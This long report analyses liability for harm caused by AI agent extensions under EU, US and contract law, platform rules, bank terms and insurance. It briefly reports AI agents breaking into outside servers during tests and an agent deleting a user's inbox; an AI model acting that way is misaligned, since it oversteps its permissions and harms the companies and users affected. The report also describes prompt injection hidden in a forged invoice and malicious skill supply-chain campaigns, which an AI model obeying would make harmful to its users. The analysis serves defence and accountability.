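The user who paid the forged $5,000 invoice gets no compensation under the directive, even if the platform consented to the extension or wrote it, because recital 24 excludes purely financial loss. The directive therefore gives platforms little extra reason to exclude payment extensions, although such extensions can cause financial losses. The user may still have a claim under contract or another law. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details, according to ActuIA.

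The family whose photographs the extension erased can claim compensation if they used the photographs only privately. The platform is liable if the extension was within its control or the assistant's own design was defective. The family can recover the cost of restoring the files, but national law determines whether they can also recover for the sentimental loss. The claim could fail if one of the parents sometimes sold copies of the pictures, because the directive excludes data used even partly for work.

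The visitor has the best claim, even without having bought the robot. Suppose again that the injury costs $600,000 and the firm can pay $200,000. If the robot's maker presented the extension as part of the robot, the visitor can collect the full $600,000 from the maker. If the owner installed the extension through an open interface, the maker is liable only if the robot itself was defective, perhaps because it had no speed limit near people. If the robot wasn't defective, the visitor can collect only the firm's $200,000.

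Consent can also prevent the owner from claiming for damage to the robot itself. If the robot falls down the steps too, and the extension was within the robot maker's control, the owner cannot claim for the robot under the directive because the law treats the damage as a product harming itself. If the maker had not consented, the owner could claim for the robot from the firm that made the extension.

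### National laws

EU countries must write the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven were at an early stage, and five had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. As of 4 December, Austria had only a ministry draft.

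A directive does not by itself create duties between a private victim and a private company, so existing laws will remain important in countries that are late to implement it. Courts must interpret those laws in line with the directive as far as they can, but an old law may be hard to interpret as covering software.

The new laws will also differ in ways that matter to platforms. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Finland's draft omits the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany and at least eight other countries keep it. Claims over a new kind of attack on assistants could therefore succeed in Finland but fail in Germany. The German and Slovak drafts left out the special rule on waivers for small software firms. The German government considered the rule unnecessary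 because ordinary contract law already allows such waivers.

Denmark's draft would also make distributors liable unless they can prove they were not at fault. If the rule covers extension directories, their operators would have a reason to review extensions and keep records of their reviews. But Reed Smith questions whether EU law allows Denmark to adopt such a rule.

### The dispute over AI liability

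In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's fault caused what its AI did. In countries whose fault-based laws cover financial loss, the directive might have helped the user who paid the forged invoice.

According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law.

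The argument resumed after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. In a parliamentary debate that October, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability law that also covered the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act already provided a full set of rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin that month.

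The AI Act lets regulators investigate and fine companies but does not give victims a right to damages. The product liability directive does not compensate a business whose systems an agent has damaged, and a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service. Van Sparrentak therefore has a good case that existing law does not fully cover accidents during testing.

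For extensions, the biggest gap in current liability law is financial loss. A new law that covered it could make platforms liable for many more failures of payment tools, increasing the pressure to restrict those tools. But if liability depended on fault, a platform could defend itself by showing that it had reviewed an extension carefully, instead of fearing that the review would count as consent.

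## Tracing the cause when an agent's extension does harm

European courts may soon presume a defect when an AI system is too complex for the victim to explain, but a company can rebut the presumption if it can show what really happened. That is often hard with agents, because several companies' software contributes to a single action. A forged $5,000 invoice might turn into a payment like this:

1. A fraudster emails the invoice in the name of the user's real supplier.
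2. The user tells the assistant to pay this week's bills.
3. The assistant searches the mailbox through an email extension, and the model receives the invoice's text.
4. The model picks the bill-paying extension and fills in the payee, account number and amount.
5. The platform asks the user to confirm, or sends the call straight away.
6. The extension uses the user's access token to order the payment, and the bank carries it out.

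The user sees only that $5,000 has gone to a stranger. At least six faults could cause the same loss, and some of them don't involve a forged invoice.

| Fault | Who could probably prevent it most cheaply | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious extension: it swaps the supplier's account number for the fraudster's | the directory, by testing the extension before listing it | the account number the assistant sent and the different one the bank received |
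| Careless extension: it never compares the account number with earlier invoices | the extension's maker | the extension's code and the supplier's earlier invoices |
| Harmful update: a new version of a safe extension redirects payments | the platform, by holding back new versions until it has checked them | digital fingerprints of the version it reviewed and the version that ran |
| Misleading text: hidden words in the invoice tell the model to pay at once | the platform, by asking the user to confirm any new account number | everything the model read, with the source of each part |
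| Model error: the model copies the account number from the wrong email | the platform or the model's developer | what the model read and the call it wrote |
| Excessive permissions: the token allows payments of any size to anyone | the platform, by setting a low default limit | the token's scopes and the screen on which the user approved them |

The bank might be able to stop all six by comparing the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. If the extension skipped the check and the platform skipped the confirmation, a court may have to divide the loss between the two companies, because either precaution would have prevented it.

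When an extension runs on its maker's own machines, the platform can't inspect its code, but investigators can still use records to locate a fault. If the records show that the assistant sent the right account number and the bank received a wrong one, the number changed somewhere in between.

Investigators will find it hard to tell whether hidden instructions or ordinary model error caused the harm, because a log records what the model read but not why it acted. They could run the same request many times, with and without the hidden instructions. If the model pays a forged invoice in 60 of 100 runs with the instructions and 2 of 100 without, the instructions probably caused about 97 per cent of the payments in the first group (58 of 60). This test needs the same version of the model, which its developer may have retired by the time of a trial.

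### The ClawHub attacks

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and ClawHub is its skill directory. Koi (2026), a security company, examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones. It traced 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, ClawHavoc. The attackers disguised these skills as useful tools, such as video summarisers and cryptocurrency trackers, and told users that the skills needed an extra program to work. That program stole passwords and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

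Other counts range from 76 to 1,184. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 by hand, but its researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, counts 1,184, including skills that ClawHub had already removed. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), those 1,184 came from twelve accounts, one of which published 677. To publish a skill, an attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

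In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article on insuring such risks, the actuary Li reports that the attacks compromised more than 9,000 installations. The users apparently bore the losses themselves. The security reports mention no compensation or lawsuit, and a victim would have struggled to find a defendant worth suing. ClawHub had not verified publishers' identities, and OpenClaw's creator was handing the project to an open-source foundation, which may not have much money. The chilling argument assumes that the platform can pay when the extension's maker can't, but in this case perhaps neither could.

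ClawHub added automated scanning and kept accepting skills from the public, though no court had ordered it to change anything. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then looked for harmful skills that the scanners had missed between February and May 2026. It reported five, and OpenClaw deleted them all. Two installed password-stealing programs, much like those in the first wave. Another gave financial advice that always recommended products on which its publisher earned a commission, and the publisher could change the recommendations at any time without editing the skill. A user who made a bad investment on that advice might never suspect the skill.

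### Extensions that became harmful later

The first known malicious MCP server was a copy of Postmark's email tool. It worked properly for 15 versions. In September 2025, its developer added one line of code that secretly sent him a copy of every email that users' assistants sent through it, including password resets and invoices. The security firm Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were affected, based on 1,500 downloads a week. That may be too high, since ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts the total at about 1,643 downloads, some of which were probably repeats.

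Identity checks would probably not have stopped this developer, who used his real name and had a record of legitimate projects. They would have helped victims sue him, though Koi does not report that anyone did. He deleted the package when Koi contacted him, but copies already on users' machines kept forwarding emails.

Theft of this kind can also lead to a later loss that is hard to trace. Someone who has read a company's real invoices can forge a convincing one. If an assistant pays the forged invoice six months later through a different extension, the user will probably blame the payment tool, and the email tool that stole the real invoices may be gone by then.

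Attackers used the same method on a larger scale in 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, they copied popular skills on skills.sh, a directory owned by the software company Vercel. The copies were harmless at first. Once they had built up a good download count, the attackers changed them to steal login details. One family of these skills showed more than 1.7 million installs, but Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the original report, warns that the counter adds up installs across many skills and does not count separate users. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills, though users still had to delete any they had installed.

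A harmful update can do its damage quickly. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) describes a poisoned update to an extension for a code editor, not an agent. The extension had about 2.2 million installs and a "verified publisher" badge. The update was available for roughly 18 minutes, and in that time it gave attackers a way into GitHub, where they copied about 3,800 internal code repositories. A record of which extension a user had installed that day would not show whether they had the bad version.

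Reviews before installation also miss some attacks. In November 2026, investigators counted 487 public code repositories carrying malware that had first spread through fake "improved" versions of popular skills, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). One of the fake skills was still on skills.sh, where it had passed three security audits.

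### How common are unsafe extensions?

The incident reports come mostly from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and they reveal little about the average extension. Five broader studies give a better idea. Three cover skills: *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Two cover MCP servers: *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) and *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026).

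| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills, December 2025 | automated analysis of code and instructions, without running them | about 26 per cent had a possible vulnerability; about 5 per cent looked malicious |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills, January 2026 | pattern search; ran the 4,287 suspects with fake passwords as bait; reviewed the results by hand | 157 malicious (0.16 per cent) |
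| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills, July–August 2026 | an AI model read each skill; researchers ran nearly all of them in isolation | 5.4 per cent looked malicious or suspicious |
| Padilla | 414 live MCP servers, July 2026 | tested them over the internet | 68 vulnerabilities; 91.8 per cent lacked OAuth, a standard login system |
| Kraishan | code of 14,353 MCP servers, August 2026 | pattern search, corrected by checking a sample by hand | about 7.6 per cent had a serious weakness |

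Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. Liu's team and Pandey's team both sampled the marketplace skillsmp. Liu's team found that about 0.2 per cent of skills were malicious, while Pandey's found some sign of a threat in 6.6 per cent. Liu's team required proof from a skill's behaviour, so it missed any skill that did nothing harmful during a short test. Pandey's team accepted an AI model's judgement, and about a third of the skills it flagged were openly described as hacking tools. When Pandey's team rescanned 89 skills, the verdict changed for 16 per cent of them.

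False alarms make a platform less open. Liu and colleagues confirmed that 157 of the 4,287 skills that matched suspicious patterns were malicious. A platform that removed all 4,287 would have lost about 26 other skills for each confirmed malicious one. The marketplaces' own scanners are also inconsistent. They flagged 46.8 per cent of skills on ClawHub but only 6 per cent on SkillsDirectory, according to *Context Matters* (2026).

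Skills with excessive access are much more common than malicious ones. Half of the skills in Pandey's sample could apparently run commands on the user's computer. The skill format has a field in which makers can list the tools a skill uses, but only 12.7 per cent filled it in, and 59 per cent of those left out something their skill could do. Listing a tool spares the user from having to approve it, but doesn't stop the skill from using others.

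Researchers disagree about how common hidden instructions in tool descriptions, the best-known attack on MCP, are. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier study that found MCP-specific weaknesses of this type in 5.5 per cent of 1,899 servers. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found suspicious descriptions on only 18 of 67,057 servers, and Kraishan found none. Kraishan's scanner could detect only obvious cases, but those do seem to be rare.

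His most useful finding for liability is that, of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6 per cent had their description rewritten or their address changed while all their identifiers stayed the same. Most of these changes were probably routine. But the MCP Registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a victim could not use it to prove that a payment tool worked differently on the day of the loss.

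None of these studies measured how often users lost money. An insurer or a court applying Learned Hand's test needs the probability and size of a loss. The rate of flagged extensions is a poor substitute for either, because a serious weakness may never be exploited and a single malicious extension can steal money from thousands of people.

### When the agent picks the tool

In the cases about pumps and loaders, a person decided which part went with which machine. An assistant may instead pick an extension while working, or hand part of the job to another company's agent, which picks its own tools. In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan argues that existing law does not fit this arrangement.

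The component parts doctrine, she writes, assumes that someone chose the parts in advance. If an assistant combines three companies' products on its own, it is unclear whether its developer "assembled" anything. Employers' liability for their staff has a similar problem, because it requires that someone authorised the work, and nobody may have authorised the third company's agent. Courts could still treat all three companies as joint wrongdoers. But to divide the loss, courts would need to know what each company contributed, and agents usually keep no record of what passed between them.

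One reply is that the platform set the rules the assistant uses to choose extensions, even if no person made the particular choice. Suppose a user has installed two payment extensions, and only one checks a supplier's account number against earlier invoices. The assistant picks the other because its description matches the request more closely. The platform could have instructed the assistant to prefer extensions that make this check, or to ask the user. It decided not to, just as a factory owner decides how an automated line sorts parts.

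This reply is persuasive when the platform limits the choice to its own directory, ranks the extensions and writes the instructions for choosing. A court could find that such a platform participated substantially in the integration, unlike a robot maker that only publishes an interface. The claimant would still have to show that the integration made the product defective, and one bad choice under sensible rules might not be enough.

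The reply is weaker when other people influence the choice. The user may have connected an unreviewed server, and its maker may have written the description so that the model would choose it. Li and Gao found that assistants carry out operations suggested by such text without checking them independently. The platform is therefore still partly to blame, but it has a better argument for sharing the loss.

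The reply is weakest when several agents are involved. If the assistant passes the bill to another company's accounting agent, and that agent picks the payment tool, the first platform set only the rules for choosing the accounting agent. Srinivasan suggests that in these cases legislators could have the law presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. Victims would then know whom to sue, but platforms would also have a reason to keep work away from other companies' agents, which would make them less open.

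### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a home robot knocked a visitor down the steps and the visitor sued the robot's maker and owner, neither could argue in defence that the robot had acted on its own.

The law removes one specific argument, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains, but it doesn't determine who pays. The claimant must still establish a legal basis for the claim, and the platform can still argue that it took reasonable care or that the extension sent the money to the wrong account. Srinivasan points out that when several companies' agents interact, the law does not settle which company should bear the loss. The two-person firm might not be covered. If its extension is an ordinary payment program with no AI, the firm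 can say that it did not develop, modify or use an AI system, and blame the assistant.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the non-profit group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology cited AB 316 when it sued OpenAI in September 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that July. The group wants a court order against further break-ins, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. The case appears to be the first public one that tries to hold a developer liable for its rogue AI's actions, but it concerns OpenAI's own agents and involves no outside extension. Kovacs (2026) reported the same week in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic regarded liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

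### Whose agent is it?

The law of agency deals with people who act on someone else's behalf. The person they act for, the principal, is bound by what they do with *actual authority*, meaning the principal's express or implied permission. The principal is also bound by what they do with *apparent authority*, meaning that the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe they have permission. Someone who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it afterwards.

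These rules don't fit the forged invoice neatly. The user authorised the assistant to pay the supplier, not a fraudster. But the bank received a valid access token and may argue that relying on it was reasonable. If the user had clicked "Allow always", the platform may argue that this gave express permission for every later payment. The outcome could depend on the wording of the approval screen.

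Two rulings suggest that companies can't easily avoid liability for AI they supply or deploy. A Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let job applicants sue a company whose software screened them for employers, reasoning that the company could be liable as the employers' agent. By that reasoning, a platform might be liable for tasks it performs for its customers, although both cases involved the company's own software.

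An agent may need the outside service's permission as well as the user's. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. The customers had agreed to the access but Amazon had not, and the judge thought Amazon would probably win under federal and state hacking laws. The case then went to the Ninth Circuit. A bank that has banned agents could make the same complaint about a bill-paying extension, and may refuse to refund a customer who gave an agent access.

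### What a court would need to know

A liability rule for extensions can work only if someone can answer the questions it raises. In the forged-invoice case, these might include:

- Which extension ran, in which version, and who made it?
- What did the model read, and where did each part come from?
- Which tools could the assistant have chosen, and what rules did the platform give it for choosing?
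- What did the assistant send to the extension, and what did the bank receive?
- What had the user approved, and what did the approval screen tell them?
- What did the platform already know about the extension from scans and complaints?

The rules differ in how many facts a court must establish. If a platform had to pay for every loss that an extension caused, the victim would need to prove little more than that the extension ran and misdirected the payment. Under Europe's consent rule, the court must also establish whether the platform approved the extension. Under negligence, the court must also establish what the platform had learned and what it could have done about it.

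The user who lost $5,000 probably has a bank statement, the forged invoice and perhaps a chat history. The platform may hold most of the other evidence, the extension's maker may hold the code, and some evidence may not exist. According to Li, when OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, it was difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. Most users, who don't work on AI, would have less chance of working it out.

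## What agent platforms do now: review, contracts and insurance

Courts have barely begun to decide who pays when an agent's extension causes harm. Meanwhile, platforms, banks and insurers have written their own rules, which mostly leave the loss with the user or with an extension maker who may not be able to pay.

### Four directories compared

OpenAI and Anthropic run reviewed directories for ChatGPT and Claude. The MCP Registry and OpenClaw's skill directory, ClawHub, accept almost anyone.

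| | ChatGPT | Claude | MCP Registry | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build? | anyone, unless their workspace restricts it | anyone | anyone | anyone |
| Who may distribute? | verified people and firms whose plugin passes review | makers whose software passes review; others may share a web address | anyone who controls the name they publish under | in early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old |
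| Who may install? | most users | most users, but on a Team plan an owner must add unreviewed connectors | up to each assistant | anyone running OpenClaw |
| What may extensions do? | many things, but not move money or sell digital goods | many things, but not move money without written permission | up to each assistant | almost anything the agent can do on the user's computer |

The two-person firm could not list its bill-paying extension in OpenAI's or Anthropic's directory. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid plugins that transfer money or make investment trades. Anthropic's directory policy excludes software that carries out financial transactions, unless Anthropic agrees in writing.

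OpenAI's ban applies more widely than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) repeat the ban and cover connectors that a developer builds for private use, so the firm would break them even if it never sought a listing. Anthropic's policy covers only its directories, so a Claude user could still add the firm's server as an unreviewed custom connector. The firm would then not have accepted the directory's terms, including the promise to cover Anthropic's losses. Some of the riskiest extensions may therefore reach Claude users by the route with the fewest protections.

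The implant case suggested that an AI platform would drop particular uses, such as payments, before it closed to outsiders altogether. The bans fit that prediction, but neither company explains them in its rules. Possible reasons include fear of lawsuits, fraud, the licences that many places require for moving other people's money, and a wish to control payments. OpenAI is testing its own checkout system with selected marketplace partners and does not let plugins embed anyone else's. A shop selling physical goods may still send buyers to its own website to pay.

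OpenAI's ban applies to a large bank as much as to the two-person firm, so a worry about makers who can't pay does not explain it very well. Anthropic could at least use its written exceptions to admit the bank and refuse the firm.

### What the companies review

OpenAI's reviewers need to see each operation the model can call. A maker may not hide several operations behind one general-purpose tool, because the server could then do things nobody had checked. The maker must also label each tool to show whether it only reads data, whether it can destroy anything, and whether it reaches beyond a limited set of accounts or data. If the firm's extension can delete scanned bills, the firm must mark that tool as destructive. ChatGPT can use the label when deciding whether to ask the user before running the tool.

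The maker writes these labels, though an automated review checks for incorrect ones. OpenAI also scans skills automatically and requires a working demo account for servers that need a login.

Anthropic asks makers for a test account and at least three working examples, and says it reviews software both before and after listing it. Its policy forbids hidden instructions and any instruction that makes Claude fetch further behavioural instructions from elsewhere. The ban on fetching instructions helps stop makers from passing a review and then changing what their extension does. It would probably have excluded the ClawHub skill whose publisher could alter its financial advice without editing the skill. Anthropic also requires connectors in finance, law, medicine and insurance to get the user's explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action.

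Both companies forbid tool makers from writing descriptions that interfere with the model's use of other makers' tools. The rule partly addresses the problem of an agent picking a bad payment tool because its description was more persuasive. It also strengthens the argument that the platform set the rules for the agent's choice.

Both companies review extensions, but neither accepts a duty to monitor them. This wording could matter in court, because in *Calise v. Meta*, Section 230 did not stop Facebook users from suing over a broken promise to moderate advertisements. A platform that reviews extensions without promising to do so gives its users less to sue over. Anthropic's statement that it conducts "initial and ongoing reviews" is closer to a promise than anything in OpenAI's developer terms.

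OpenAI also tells ChatGPT users that it has not verified third-party apps and that using them is at the user's own risk, according to OraCore's *OpenAI service terms put app risk on users*. Such a warning may help OpenAI defend against a claim by a user who agreed to it. It would not bind someone who did not agree to it, such as a visitor injured by a robot, and in the European Union a company cannot use its terms to exclude liability for a defective product.

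Either company may remove an extension at any time and for any reason, though OpenAI offers an appeal. OpenAI may also end its agreement with a maker immediately if it decides an app creates a "risk of liability or harm". This clause is the clearest link between liability and closing a platform in either company's rules. But it groups liability with harm, and it doesn't show that OpenAI has ever ended an agreement over liability.

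### What a maker's indemnity is worth

A maker who accepts OpenAI's terms must defend OpenAI against claims related to the maker's app and pay any losses and legal fees. The terms set no limit on this indemnity, but they cap OpenAI's own liability to the maker at $100. Anthropic's directory terms contain a similar indemnity, which also covers users' interactions with the software. Anthropic's earlier terms, from around the opening of its directory in July 2025, already included an indemnity, so it was not a response to the attacks on extensions in late 2025 and 2026.

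Suppose the firm lists an extension that only files bills, and a fault in it erases the photographs of 400 families. Restoring them costs $800,000, and the firm has $200,000. How much the platform can recover from the firm under the indemnity then depends on who claims first and whether the platform is liable.

- If a court makes the platform pay the full $800,000, the platform can recover $200,000 from the firm and loses $600,000.
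- If the families have already collected the firm's $200,000, the platform pays the remaining $600,000 and the indemnity is worth nothing.
- If the platform wins but spends $150,000 on lawyers, it can claim that sum from the firm. The firm now owes $950,000. If it goes bankrupt and its creditors share the money in proportion to what they are owed, the platform gets about $31,600 and the families about $168,400.

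In the last case, the indemnity moves $31,600 from the families to a company that was not at fault. An indemnity from a small maker therefore cannot protect the platform from a large award, but it can still reduce what victims receive.

The indemnity might also apply when the platform is partly to blame, for instance because the model selected the wrong folder. OpenAI's clause makes no exception for OpenAI's own mistakes, but many American courts will not make one party pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly requires it.

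An unlimited indemnity is a bigger burden for makers who could honour it. Suppose an extension has a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing the platform $800,000. The indemnity's expected cost is $800 for a company that can pay in full, but only $200 for the two-person firm, which has just $200,000 to lose. A cautious bank might therefore decline to list its extension while the firm accepts the terms.

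Neither company's terms require makers to buy insurance or show that they have money. By contrast, Amazon requires its larger sellers to have liability insurance, and implant suppliers demanded proof of it from their customers. The lack of a requirement suggests that AI companies don't yet expect to pay many claims over outside extensions, or that they think banning payments has removed the worst of the risk. It also lets small makers get a listing without paying for insurance.

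The two companies also differ on fees. Anthropic promises in its *Partnership FAQ* that its directory will always be free and that all makers go through the same review. OpenAI says makers may face minor verification charges and reserves the right to charge for submissions. In Hua and Spier's model, an application fee that the platform keeps after a rejection can cheaply deter harmful makers. Anthropic's promise rules out such a fee, though one large enough to deter attackers might also deter hobbyists.

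### Banks and other outside services

A bill-paying agent also needs access to a bank. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use*, customers are responsible for errors by an AI agent they use, even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". The agent must identify itself, label its traffic and answer truthfully if anyone asks whether it is human. The bank may block it at any time.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* describes similar terms that took effect on 24 November 2026. The bank may treat a request from an outside AI tool as if the customer had made it, and may block some tools. That week, Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reported that three large banks were warning customers that they might have to pay for agents' mistakes.

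These terms do not settle who pays. American banks must normally refund electronic transfers that a consumer did not authorise. But a consumer who gives someone else a card or login details may have to cover the payments that person makes, including unintended ones. If courts treat an AI agent like that person, JPMorgan's clause adds little to existing law. If they don't, the bank may still owe a refund despite the clause, because its terms also preserve its legal responsibilities to its clients. The answer could depend on whether the user gave the agent a password or approved a limited access token.

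PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* reports that Docker, a software company, requires customers to cover Docker's losses from third-party claims over what AI agents do. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and video, disclaims liability for anything its outside AI providers generate. Splunk, a data analysis company, appears to accept more responsibility, including for defects in its AI features and its own gross negligence. PromptArmor sells alerts about changes to such terms, so it has a reason to collect alarming examples, but it quotes most of the clauses directly.

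PromptArmor also points out that nobody can guarantee a language model will always answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. A customer could therefore break JPMorgan's rules through no fault of their own, and the bank might use the breach as another reason to refuse a refund.

Under these terms, a user whose assistant pays a forged $5,000 invoice may be unable to recover the money. The bank may treat the payment as the user's own, and the platform may say that the user accepted the risk. The firm owes the money, but if 500 users have each lost $5,000, its $200,000 will cover only 40 of them.

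### What insurers will cover

Businesses usually rely on commercial general liability insurance to cover injuries and property damage they cause. Insurers often base these policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional forms that let insurers exclude losses from generative AI. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A lawyer quoted in the article has seen more and more insurers file with state regulators to use the forms.

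*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the forms define generative AI as a machine-based system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text and code. An AI assistant clearly fits this definition, but the firm's extension may contain no AI. If the assistant calls the extension to send a robot to the door and the robot injures a visitor, the firm's insurer could still argue that the injury arose from generative AI. The exclusion could therefore remove cover for bodily injury, the kind of harm that ordinary liability policies handle best.

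The law firm Fenwick compares the exclusions to the early history of cyber insurance. Insurers first found that old policies might unintentionally cover hacking, then excluded it, and later sold separate policies for it. If AI insurance follows the same path, the exclusions may be a step towards AI cover that is sold separately. Snape (2026) reports in *Does AI need its own insurance market?* that dedicated AI policies are becoming more common, but that much of the risk still falls under several older kinds of insurance.

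The insurer Cowbell launched one of the new policies in November 2026, for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. The policy covers a business's own losses and claims that others make against it (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). It applies when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data, produces unsafe output or is manipulated by an attacker. A shop whose assistant paid a forged invoice might therefore have a claim. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, describes the policy as a response to gaps in standard cyber and general liability cover.

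The policy is for businesses "deploying AI agents that act on their behalf" (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). That describes the shop better than the two-person firm, which writes a tool for other people's agents. The firm could instead look for the professional liability insurance that software companies buy, but it would have to check that policy for an AI exclusion too. Cowbell sells its policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which gives an insurer more freedom over prices and wording but usually means that no state guarantee fund pays claims if the insurer fails.

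No public price appears to exist for insuring a small extension maker, and the security studies contain no loss figures that insurers could use to set one.

Even at a fair price, the firm might not choose to buy insurance. In the earlier example, a flaw had a one-in-ten chance of costing users $2.5 million, so an insurer would have to charge at least $250,000 to cover it, which is more than the firm owns. If a $50,000 security review cut that chance to one in a thousand, the premium could fall to about $2,500, before the insurer's expenses and profit. But the review and insurance would together cost $52,500, while the firm's expected loss without them is only $20,000. The firm would buy them only if a platform or customer insisted.

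The firm also could not recover the cost from ChatGPT users alone, because OpenAI forbids makers from adding surcharges for people who reach a service through ChatGPT. Plastics suppliers had a similar problem because they could not charge implant makers more than other customers.

An insurer might also take over some of the platform's screening. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block dangerous calls and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would have a financial reason to block harmful calls, even from an extension no platform had reviewed. But it might also block useful ones, since it would pay for the losses without sharing the benefits.

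### What has opened and closed since 2023

OpenAI let outside companies offer ChatGPT plugins from March 2023 and withdrew the feature about a year later. By then it had introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that can also call outside services, and presented them as an improvement on plugins. No one seems to have sued over a plugin before the withdrawal. Outside companies could still connect their services through GPTs, so OpenAI was changing its product more than it was restricting outside access.

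The major changes after that made the platforms more open. In July 2025, Anthropic opened a directory of local extensions and connectors to remote services, according to The Hans India's *Anthropic Introduces Comprehensive Directory for Claude Connector Tools* (2025). That December, OpenAI began accepting apps from developers for review and publication, according to its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*. The common plugin format followed in 2026.

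The timing is mild evidence against the argument that liability discourages openness. The EU published its new product liability directive in 2024, before either company opened its directory, so both could already see that approving an extension might make them liable in Europe. But the rule did not yet apply and a successful claim was unlikely in the meantime, so even a cautious company could open its directory at little risk.

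Security is the best explanation for some of the new restrictions, such as the scanning that ClawHub introduced after the password-stealing attacks.

Commercial motives are easier to see in other platform rules. Under OpenAI's guidelines, plugins should offer something that ChatGPT can't already do. OpenAI presents this as a way to make plugins useful, but it also protects OpenAI's own features from competition. Liability doesn't explain the rule well, because an outside calendar tool is no more dangerous once ChatGPT has its own calendar. Anthropic's separate Claude Marketplace, launched in March 2026, admits only applications that run on Claude. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that this could encourage start-ups to build Anthropic's models into their products.

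Computing costs have also influenced the rules, though less visibly. Anthropic tells makers of MCP servers to be "frugal" with tokens, the units of text a model processes, and to keep their use in proportion to the task. It also limits free users to one custom connector, which might save computing but may just be meant to encourage them to subscribe.

The most restrictive changes have come from banks. At least five large American banks block outside agents from customer accounts, and the broker Charles Schwab stops Meta's personal agent, Muse, from moving money, according to *When An AI Agent Calls Your Insurer, Who Sent It?* (Hinton, 2026). In October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that admitting any outside agent would be "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*).

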